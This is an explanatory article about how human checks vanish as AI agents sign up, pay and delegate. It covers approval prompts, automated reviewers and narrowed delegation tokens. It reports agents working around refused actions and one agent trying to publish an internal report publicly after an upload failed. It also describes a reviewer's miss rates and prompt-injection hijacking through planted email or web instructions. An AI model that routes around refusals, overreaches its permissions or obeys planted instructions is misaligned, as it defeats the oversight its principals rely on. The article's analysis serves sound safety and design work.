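# How human checkpoints disappear when AI agents buy, sign up and delegate

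## Steps that used to need a person, and why they worked as checks

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to work on a task over many steps, without a person directing each one. An agent asked to update a shop's price list might open the files, edit them, run a test, find an error and fix it, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

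Until recently, only a person could easily open an account with a supplier, type in a card number, tick the box under the terms and tell a colleague what it cost. These steps took time, but they also caught mistakes and fraud, often though nobody had planned them as checks. Agents now carry out many of them, so the checking stops unless it happens somewhere else.

### What agents act with

A tool is a program or online service that an agent can call, for example to search the web, send an email or run code. Many agents reach their tools through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024 (McCaffrey, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, 2026). By July 2026, developers were downloading the software kits for MCP more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28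 to Claude* (2026).

An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of the task. The agent that starts them and combines their work is the lead agent. It can start too many. A participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of agents that write software, described an agent that started several thousand subagents, which lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory.

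An agent usually uses an account by presenting an access token, a digital pass that lets its holder use a service within set limits. A token generally doesn't show who is using it, only that the holder may act, so a person, an agent or a thief can present the same one. A digital signature gives stronger evidence. The signer computes it from a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this key signed the message and that the message hasn't changed since. Connecting a key or an account to a real person requires an identity check, which banks call KYC ("know your customer"). The company verifies who a customer is, for instance from a passport, before providing service.

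### Designed and incidental checkpoints

A checkpoint stops an action until someone or something has checked it. Organisations create some checkpoints deliberately. A manager signs off an expense, for example, so that the employee who spends the money isn't the only one to see the bill. Auditors call such arrangements internal control. *An Introduction to Internal Control*, from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, uses the term for the rules and procedures an organisation uses to try to run efficiently, report accurately and obey the law. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook for federal agencies, gives priority to preventive controls, which stop a bad payment before it goes out, over detective controls, which find it afterwards.

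Other steps worked as checks by accident, because they needed a person for practical reasons. For example, a website asks for a card number to collect payment, but a buyer who has to fetch a card and type sixteen digits next to a total also gets a chance to notice that the total is wrong.

Long before AI agents, legal scholar Harry Surden's *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) drew a similar distinction for privacy, between explicit structural constraints, such as a fence, and latent ones, which are by-products of the technology of the day. For example, people stayed fairly anonymous because gathering and combining records about them took too much work, whether or not a law forbade it. A new technology can quickly remove this kind of protection by reducing the work involved, and policymakers may realize they relied on it only after it is gone. Latent constraints also deter harmless and useful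 conduct along with the bad, so losing an incidental checkpoint is partly a gain, and a replacement can target harmful conduct more narrowly.

The two kinds are harder to separate inside companies. Stone, Pledger and Heiken (2026), in *The Gatekeeper is leaving*, argue that the screens of business software "quietly carried" many of a firm's controls, such as checks on what staff typed and the routing of requests to an approver. Companies designed those checks but took for granted that every transaction would pass through a screen. Stone and colleagues report that when a program writes directly to the accounting system, approval steps are skipped and the errors surface months later. They work for PwC, which sells advice on controls, and they draw on experience without giving a count of cases. Their explanation is still plausible, because even a well-designed check fails if only humans go through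 it.

### Four things a checkpoint can do

A checkpoint can identify who is acting, authorise the action, slow it down, and leave a record. An ordinary card payment does all four to some degree. The card and the code the bank texts to the buyer's phone point to a particular cardholder. The cardholder agrees to the total on the screen. Finding the card takes a minute, and the statement later lists the charge.

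A system can have some of these functions without the others, and people who write rules for agents already treat several of them separately. The companion report to *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on AI safety research, has separate principles for traceable identity, least privilege (no more access than the task needs), interruptibility, auditability and human oversight.

Delay is the function that companies are happiest to remove. In *Your AI Agent Can Now Buy the Domain Too* (2026), OSIR, a company that registers web addresses, advertises its service for agents by comparing it with the old routine of opening a browser, hunting for a card, typing the number and waiting for the bank's code. In the new routine, the assistant states the price, the user says yes, and the purchase takes about three seconds. The user still authorises the purchase and the order still leaves a record,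 but the delay has nearly gone.

That hardly matters for one web address at about ten dollars, but engineers sometimes add delay on purpose. Ohm and Frankle's *Desirable Inefficiency* describes how an iPhone locks after a wrong passcode, for longer with each further mistake. This delays the owner by a few seconds but makes trying thousands of codes impractical. Manual sign-up had a similar effect by accident, since a person can open only so many accounts in an afternoon. Delay also gives users time to intervene. When an agent continues without input at each step, they have fewer chances to do so before its actions take effect, a problem that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists among the ways such arrangements fail. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) takes up the idea of "microboundaries" from earlier design research. These are small, deliberate interruptions that keep some oversight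 without handing every step back to a person.

A record helps only after the event. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a sent message records consent too late. They also distinguish a log from accountability, which requires somebody who can question the action and have it corrected. A log only provides evidence for doing so.

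### A web application for a small shop

Suppose a small shop wants a web application where customers can place orders. It needs a domain (the web address), a hosting company to run the application and a database to hold the orders. Before AI agents existed, the owner and an employee who could program would have gone through these steps.

| Step | What a person did | Kind of checkpoint | What it did |
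|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the supplier | Compared domain, hosting and database companies | Incidental | Authorised, slowed |
| Signing up | Opened an account with each company and confirmed an email address | Partly designed | Identified, slowed, recorded |
| Accepting terms | Ticked a box under each contract | Designed, by the supplier | Authorised, recorded |
| Paying | Typed a card number and entered the bank's code | Card number incidental, code designed | All four |
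| Fetching the access token | Copied it from the supplier's website into the application | Incidental | Slowed |
| Approving the expense | The owner looked at the cost and agreed | Designed | Authorised, recorded |
| Approving the release | Someone read the code and let it go live | Designed | Authorised, slowed, recorded |

By 2026 an agent can do nearly all of this. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and sells domains, announced in April that agents could open accounts, buy domains and put applications online for their users, through a sign-up system it designed with the payments company Stripe. Until then, getting an account, a way to pay and an access token had been "tasks that humans handle directly". Banna reports in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that agents make 70% of the requests for Stripe's programming resources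 that arrive through its command-line software.

The owner still has to sign in to Stripe. If this opens a browser window, Stripe instructs the agent to wait until the owner confirms. The owner also adds a card if Stripe has none and, if the shop already has a Cloudflare account, grants access to it. Cloudflare requires a human to accept its terms of service, but it requires no other human step.

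Accepting a supplier's terms by hand was also a check, though a weak one. Stripe's software connects to more than 60 suppliers and has a setting that accepts a supplier's terms automatically. Stripe publishes an example command that uses this setting while adding an analytics service on a chosen plan. In its developer terms from March, Stripe (2026) treats the decision to add a service as acceptance of that supplier's contract. Few people read such contracts when they ticked the boxes by hand, but someone at the shop at least knew that a contract existed. The shop loses that knowledge when acceptance is automatic.

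No person needs to choose the supplier either. The agent picks from a catalog, a machine-readable list of services, based on the request and the owner's stated preferences. A spending cap limits the expense. Cloudflare gives the default as $100 a month per supplier, and Stripe warns that the cap applies to each supplier separately. If the shop gets its domain and hosting from Cloudflare and its database from another company, the two could together charge up to $200 a month under the default caps.

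The last step is the release, and in Cloudflare's demonstration the agent puts the application live on its new domain. Banna describes a safeguard in which agents work by default in a development environment, a separate set of resources for testing, so that a stray action doesn't affect the live application. This protects against accidents, but the agent uses the same commands as a person, including one that switches environments. A company that wants somebody to read the code before customers use it has to arrange that itself.

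### What can happen to a checkpoint

Shi and DiFranzo hold that when people stop supervising each step, verification "does not disappear; it moves" into the software around the agent. That is true of the need for verification, but their own evidence gives reason to doubt that the need is met. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that they reviewed, 40 clearly described the tools an agent could use, but only 6 clearly described where the checkpoints were. They chose documents rich in technical detail, one person did most of the classifying, and companies may have controls that they don't publish, so the counts can't show how many checks are missing. The counts do show that an outsider often can't tell where a check has gone. In the shop's case, some checks have disappeared without a replacement. One of four things can happen to a checkpoint.

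A human check can disappear. Nobody at the shop now copies an access token, and nothing has replaced the pause that came with copying it. Cloudflare is testing a system that removes people more completely, in which an agent automatically pays a small fee for each use of a service. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* that no human signs up or enters a card.

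A person's approval can move earlier, from the purchase to the instruction. Stripe recommends that developers who want to avoid browser pop-ups sign in, connect the supplier accounts and add a payment method before starting the agent. A person still authorises the spending, but before the order exists. An owner who sets a spending cap in advance has agreed to purchases that nobody has thought of yet, and the quality of that consent depends on how well the owner anticipated them when writing the instruction.

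A software spending cap can do part of a shop owner's old job of approving purchases, without the "approval fatigue" that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes in people who face one request after another. But the cap only compares an amount with a limit, so it can't detect that the shop already has a database and is about to pay for a second one.

A check can also pass to another company. Cloudflare opens the shop's account because Stripe vouches for the user's identity. One sign-in can then serve dozens of suppliers, which is convenient but means that a mistake at Stripe affects all of them. A company that takes over one check need not take over the others. Stripe states that it does not screen or certify the suppliers in its catalog, and it holds users responsible for their agents' purchases "even if you did not authorize or review the transaction",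 unless Stripe's own technical error caused the purchase.

Several of these things can happen to a single step at once, because each of its functions can be handled separately. When the shop's agent buys the domain, Stripe identifies the buyer, the owner has given authorisation before the session, software enforces the limit and keeps the list of charges, and the owner no longer spends a minute looking for the card.

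## Human approval of an agent's actions

An approval prompt is an agent's request for a person's permission to take a particular action. It is the closest of the replacements for the old human steps, because a person still authorises the action and the agent waits for the answer. However, the person may approve the action without checking it. There is now a fair amount of evidence on whether people check, nearly all of it about programmers.

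### How a prompt works

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, follows the usual sequence. The agent first proposes an action, such as running a command to install a component for the shop's web application. Before anything runs, the software around the agent checks the proposal against its permission rules. Reading a file needs no permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original default settings, under which running a command or changing a file does. When permission is needed, the agent pauses while the person reviews the proposal and accepts or refuses it.

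The person approving an agent's action often has little information to judge it by. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, most prompts in commercial products are just a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

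Most products also let users stop the approval prompts. GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex, for example, let users approve an action once or for a session or longer, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes. A standing approval can cover far more than the action that led to it. Someone who allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program it writes. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly all of these rules were unlimited, either explicitly or in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off altogether.

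Refusing an action doesn't always stop an agent either, because developers design agents to look for another way when blocked. This is useful if the person objected to one particular command, but not if they objected to its aim. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, has described an agent that is asked to upgrade a database and settles on deleting and recreating it. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that, in his experience, withholding permission to delete only makes the agent look for another way to the same end, while telling it why the deletion would do damage works much better. A plain yes-or-no prompt doesn't let the person give that reason.

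### How much time approval takes

People want fewer approval prompts because reviewing every action takes so much time. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person needs 10 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing them all would take about 33 minutes of every hour. Ten such agents would require about 5.6 hours of review per hour, so a company would need six people who did nothing else.

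A person who can spare ten minutes an hour for those ten agents can look at only 60 of their 2,000 actions, or 3%, at ten seconds each. Ten seconds is also too short to review a command like "python3 setup.py", since the reviewer would have to open the file and read it.

### What approvers do

People accept nearly all the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions. Anthropic put the share at 93% when it introduced its automatic reviewer and at 97% in August 2026. Most proposed actions are harmless, and an attentive reviewer would accept those too, so these rates don't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic also says users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. This suggests that they review plans more carefully, although the two rates aren't directly comparable because rejecting a plan can be a way of asking for a different one.

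An experiment measured attention more directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous actually ran.) Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

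| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the software missed, so their review would have added very little protection beyond the software's. The share of dangerous commands they blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

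Anthropic ran this study in support of a change to its own product, and the testers had little to lose in the test environment. A developer guarding their own company's database would probably do better than 13.6%. These limitations don't explain the decline as easily, but each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the decline is based on comparing different people at different points.

Outside the laboratory, people let agents do more without approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action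 to watching and stepping in.

That argument is partly convincing. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections, and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions steer the work, but they don't show that people would notice a dangerous command in time. Humans were also less involved in harder tasks. Among companies that build on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex ones such as finding unknown security flaws. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see checks that its customers carried out elsewhere.

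Programmers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Perhaps heavy users both approve more and hear of more incidents, but a single survey can't confirm that explanation. Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, so the 61% figure may not hold for developers in general.

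For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them colleagues at Microsoft. These developers set limits before the agent starts, plan the work with it, watch it run and review the result, so approving single actions is only a small part of their oversight. They aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight and use shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

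*Let the Agent Do It?* argues that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep a project moving, rather than growing trust in the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything automatically ("YOLO mode", in programmers' slang), often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports had both problems.

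### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

Rest can cure fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents also does more lasting harm by eroding the abilities that supervision requires.

An approver has to judge each step as an expert would, while keeping track of the agent's plan and doing their own work. This takes slow, deliberate thought, but a long series of routine approvals encourages quick, habitual decisions. The agent also does the tasks the person used to practise on. The person loses track of the current state of the work and, over time, loses the skill, so they are poorly prepared to notice when something goes wrong or to take over.

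Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approvals. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further.

The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and only part of this argument rests on research about agents. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues and published complaints from developers support the claim that people take shortcuts and lose track of code they didn't write. The claim about lost skill comes mainly from older work on automation. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in, which she called an "irony of automation". Endsley and Kiris wrote in 1995 about operators falling "out of the loop". Some newer evidence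 concerns AI, but not the approval of an agent's actions. Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors who had performed colonoscopies with AI assistance, and Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with a chatbot.

Critics could reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the plan is still unfolding. This difference makes approving an agent's actions harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Only studies that follow approvers over months or years could settle this. The evidence that attention falls within a session is much stronger than the evidence that skill disappears over a career.

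### Asking only about risky actions

One fix is to ask for approval only for actions that matter. Principle 10 of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, on human oversight, acknowledges that nobody can approve every action in a long chain and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Between those points, people can monitor the agent and step in, review its work in batches, or use AI to help check it. If an agent proves reliable, the organisation can relax the approval requirements.

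Singapore's government framework for agents lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, similarly asks for approval before taking actions with real-world consequences. It also requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. ChatGPT Wallet applies the same idea to payments by having the user approve each purchase.

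A person would have far less to review if agents asked for approval only before irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls made through its programming interface were irreversible. If the same share held for the ten imaginary agents, a person would review 16 actions an hour instead of 2,000. At a minute each, that would take 16 minutes.

But a person or program has to sort the actions by risk, and a harmful action may not look risky. Reading a customer list is reversible and sending an email is routine, yet together they can leak the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem with a prompt that links the proposed action to relevant earlier ones and shows their combined effect. An agent can also do more than the task called for while staying within its permissions, and a rule based on types of action won't catch that.

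Relaxing approval requirements for agents that have been reliable has a weakness, because a hundred uneventful purchases are little evidence of how an agent will behave when a supplier's page contains instructions planted by an attacker. They are even weaker evidence if the people who approved them had stopped reading the requests.

### Approving plans and reviewing batches

A person can also approve an agent's plan instead of each step. The coding agent Devin uses this plan-level approval. People reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they engage with the plans they are asked to approve.

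An agent may not follow the plan a person approved. Mitchell and colleagues warn that experienced developers treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check stopped it, but a person who had approved "upload the report" would have had no warning of the attempt.

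In batch review, the agent finishes a unit of work and then presents all the changes at once. The person can see how they fit together, which is difficult when they arrive one at a time. This works well for files with a saved history, because the person can reject the batch and restore the old version, but badly for emails and payments, which have already gone out by the time of the review. A list of changed files also omits actions that changed no file, such as reading a password.

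Shi and DiFranzo describe a "reduced-supervision paradox": an agent becomes more useful as people watch it less, but more then depends on the software that replaces their checks. They trace an action through seven stages: permission, the action itself, a trace, a checkpoint, validation of the result, recovery, and a way for affected people to challenge what happened. Batch review depends on the later stages, which public documents describe least, and a customer choosing an agent can't count on unpublished arrangements. Of the 63 papers and documents they examined, 37 clearly described traces of what an agent did. Only 4 clearly described validation independent of the agent, 2 recovery, and 1 a way to challenge an action.

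### Software reviewers

A second AI model can judge the actions instead of a person. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described screening that adapts to risk as the only design claimed to combine low user fatigue with high security. According to the paper, no product had yet adopted it. By August, Anthropic had made auto mode, a system of this kind, the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans.

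Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without review. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. Everything else, including running commands, making web requests and starting subagents, goes to the reviewer. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about any action it flagged before deciding. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't sway the result. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to a person.

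Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of these, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

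Later tests gave better results, though some are weaker evidence for the reviewer than they seem. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents through instructions hidden in the material they read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But even with no safeguards switched on, only 0.09% of these attacks succeeded on average against the latest Claude models, so the result is mostly due to the models rather than the reviewer.

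A software reviewer's great advantage over a person is that it doesn't tire. It can still miss the same problems as the agent, particularly if one company builds both. It checks whether the user permitted an action, not whether the action is wise, so like a spending cap, it may well let the shop pay for a second database. The hard cases go back to a person who has had little practice. Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. That is a relief for users, but it also gives them fewer chances to notice something the reviewer doesn't check for.

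### Waiting periods and undoing

A waiting period holds an action for a set time and then lets it proceed unless somebody objects. The shop's agent might queue a payment to a new supplier until the evening, so that the owner can review the day's payments together. This restores some of the delay that manual steps used to provide, without requiring the owner to answer every request immediately.

The weakness of a waiting period is that it treats silence as consent. If the owner doesn't open the queue, the payment goes out a few hours later without review. Waiting also causes problems when later steps depend on the action, because the agent has to either stop or continue on the assumption that nobody will object.

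If an action can be undone, a person may not need to stop it beforehand. Google Cloud has suggested "agent undo stacks", which bundle actions so that people can reverse them together. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show how recoverable an action is, which would help people decide which actions need more attention. Neither idea helps once information has leaked.

### Keeping reviewers alert

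Better prompts and working conditions can help people stay alert when they have to approve an agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues collect measures of both kinds. An interface can have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, or have them state at a high-stakes moment what assumption their approval rests on. An employer can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI so that they keep the skill. It can also make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving an action, and stop rewarding them for volume alone.

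Employers can also test reviewers' attention by planting known errors in an agent's output, much as airports insert images of dangerous objects into X-ray scans of luggage. A reviewer who misses the planted errors may need a break or more training. This is one of the few measures that directly show whether approval still works, and it doesn't depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired. Employers could track how long reviewers take over each decision as well, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measurement.

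Most of these measures come from other fields, and some are new proposals, so their effect on people who supervise agents is uncertain. There is some early evidence that people dislike systems that make them think harder, even when those systems reduce blind reliance on AI. Rotation and shifts need several people, so a one-person shop can't use them. Prompts with fuller explanations also take longer to read. If the review time rises from 10 to 20 seconds per prompt, the ten hypothetical agents need 11 hours of review per hour instead of 5.6. Fuller prompts therefore make sense only if there are fewer of them.

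The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically oversee every decision.

### Whether approving each action makes agents less safe

Brandwine doubts that human approval deserves its reputation as the best protection. He told The Register in June 2026 that people who approve actions repeatedly start by doing a good job, then an adequate one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but misses a real emergency after weeks of false alarms. When people take a shortcut and nothing terrible happens, the shortcut becomes normal practice.

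Prompts that people approve without paying attention are useless, but they make a system less safe only if they weaken some other protection. They plausibly do so in two ways. Constant prompts drive people to switch off all checks, as many Claude Code users have done. An organisation may also rely on the approver and neglect other safeguards, leaving that person to take the blame. According to The Next Web, IBM has warned that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering".

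Data from real sessions are consistent with this view but don't prove it. In May and June 2026, Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and an AI model graded the harm. Auto mode also has a software reviewer, so the figures don't compare manual approval with no checks at all. In the experiment with paid testers, even bored approvers stopped about one dangerous command in seven.

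Amazon instead holds a person accountable for the whole workflow without asking them to approve each step. Every agent has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it acted for. That employee remains responsible if the agent causes an outage. Amazon also bans some destructive actions, caps each agent's permissions and narrows them further for each task. Brandwine doesn't claim that these limits are foolproof. If they fail and an agent deletes a database, holding the employee responsible won't restore it.

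Amazon introduced additional reviews by senior engineers after a series of incidents that internal documents linked to AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon maintains that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki.

These reviews conflict less with Brandwine's argument than they first appear to, because a senior engineer examining a proposed change makes fewer decisions than someone who answers prompts all day, and has more context for each. Anthropic similarly still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Most of the evidence against approval prompts concerns frequent, uninformative ones. The shop's owner can reasonably decide whether to pay a new supplier or put the application live, but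 not whether to allow each of 200 commands an hour.

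## How authority passes from an agent to its subagents

An owner who approves a plan for the shop's web application may see one agent on the screen while many others do the work. The lead agent has to give its subagents enough access to do their parts, and it does this without a person's involvement. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes delegation as a series of decisions that should make roles, limits and intent clear. These decisions should also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, but an access token transfers only authority.

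### From the owner to the supplier

Suppose the owner tells the lead agent to put the application online for less than $100 in total, and to avoid anything that renews automatically. The lead agent starts a subagent to get a domain. The subagent asks another company's agent for a quote and then buys the domain through a supplier's tool. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, describe a common arrangement in which the lead agent receives one broad access token and passes it unchanged to its subagents and tools. The request would then travel roughly like this:

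| Link | Access | What the receiver has of the owner's request | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner to lead agent | The shop's access token | All of it | The owner's message |
| Lead agent to subagent | The same token | The lead agent's description of the subtask | The lead agent's message, if the software keeps it |
| Subagent to outside agent | None, or the same token | Whatever the subagent writes | Each company has its own half |
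| Subagent to supplier's tool | The same token | The order itself | A purchase by the shop's account |

The owner's conditions can easily get lost when the lead agent delegates to a subagent. A subagent usually starts with its own conversation, without access to the lead agent's. If the lead agent writes only "buy a domain for the shop", the subagent may pick an offer that renews every year even if the owner ruled that out, and the supplier has no reason to refuse the order.

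A shared token also hides which agent acted. The supplier's log shows only a purchase by the shop, so identifying the agent means comparing the supplier's times with the agent software's logs, which is hard if dozens of agents were active in the same minute. The owner can't cancel the token to stop one faulty subagent without stopping all of them. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that checking whether an account had authorisation isn't enough in such chains, because every economically important step has to stay within the principal's instructions. A log that lists only purchases by the shop can't show whether each step did.

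### The confused deputy problem

A program with wide permissions can end up using them for someone who doesn't have them. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy's original example, from 1988, was a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder where it kept usage statistics, and which also held the billing file. A user without access to the billing file named it as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) explains that the problem arises when the caller names the target and the program supplies the permission.

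Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe the same failure in a chain of agents. A user asks a lead agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text asking for a payment. The lead agent passes this request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the task was only to read. The subagent has a valid token for payments, so the payment service accepts the order. The service can verify the token but not whether the user wanted a payment.

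Agents are easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler, because their instructions and the material they read arrive as the same kind of text and a language model decides what to do with it. Surapani and colleagues accept that training makes models less likely to attempt unauthorised actions, but they still want a separate program to make the final decision about access because training doesn't rule such actions out.

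### Tokens that name both the principal and the agent

According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), an outside party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the action. Some schemes aim to show websites who is behind an agent, but in a chain of agents the supplier also needs to know which agent is acting and what its limits are.

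Part of the answer already exists in OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. OAuth has a procedure called token exchange, which works like this:

1. The lead agent sends its token to the server that issues tokens and asks for a new one for the subagent.
2. The server checks its rules and issues a token, which can have fewer permissions than the original. The token lists the owner as the principal and the subagent as the one acting, with the lead agent as an earlier link.
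3. The subagent presents the new token to the supplier, whose log can then show which agent bought the domain and for whom.

This fixes much of the logging problem but leaves gaps in control. The supplier bases its decision on the token's overall permissions and the agent currently acting. Asor (2026) points out in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* that the names of earlier agents are only a historical record. The supplier can't tell from them whether each agent passed on less authority than it had. Every new link also normally requires a call to the server, which slows down a lead agent that starts many subagents and stops it if the server is down.

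### Tokens that agents can only narrow

Niyikiza and Asor each propose a token whose permissions an agent can narrow without calling a server but can never widen. The idea is older than AI agents, and two existing token formats, Macaroons and Biscuit, also let a holder add restrictions that later holders can't remove.

In the shop's case, the lead agent might hold a token for buying domains and hosting, with a limit of $100 and an expiry time one hour away. From this it makes a token for the subagent that covers only domain purchases, up to $15, for the next five minutes. In Asor's version, the new token contains a digital fingerprint of the old one, so nobody can later attach it to a more generous parent. The subagent presents the whole chain of tokens, and the supplier checks that:

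1. every signature is valid and the first token comes from an issuer the supplier trusts;
2. each fingerprint matches the token before it, and the chain is no longer than the first token allows;
3. each token's permissions, limits and expiry time fall within those of its parent;
4. the subagent has the secret key that belongs to the last token, so a thief with only a copy can't use it;
5. nobody has revoked any token in the chain, and the purchase falls within the last token's limits.

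The supplier refuses the purchase if any check fails or if the token contains a type of limit that its software doesn't recognise. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a similar design, rechecks the whole chain at every use instead of relying on an earlier result.

The invoice fraud would have failed if the lead agent had given the finance subagent a narrowed token that allowed it only to read. The email could still have fooled both agents, but the payment service would have refused the order. This protection depends on the lead agent choosing narrow permissions. An attacker who controls the lead agent can make it pass on every permission it holds.

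Dantuluri and Sundi measured how much damage a hijacked subagent could do in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. It could carry out all of them with a shared token, but an average of only 1.5 with narrowed tokens, across 2,000 random cases. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product in this field, but a bigger reason for caution is that the result follows almost directly from the design, since their program refuses anything outside the subtask. The permissions for each subtask were also already known in the simulation, whereas a real company has to work out what "get a domain for the shop" requires. Surapani and colleagues consider it an open problem to describe a task precisely enough for software to enforce and simply enough for users to understand.

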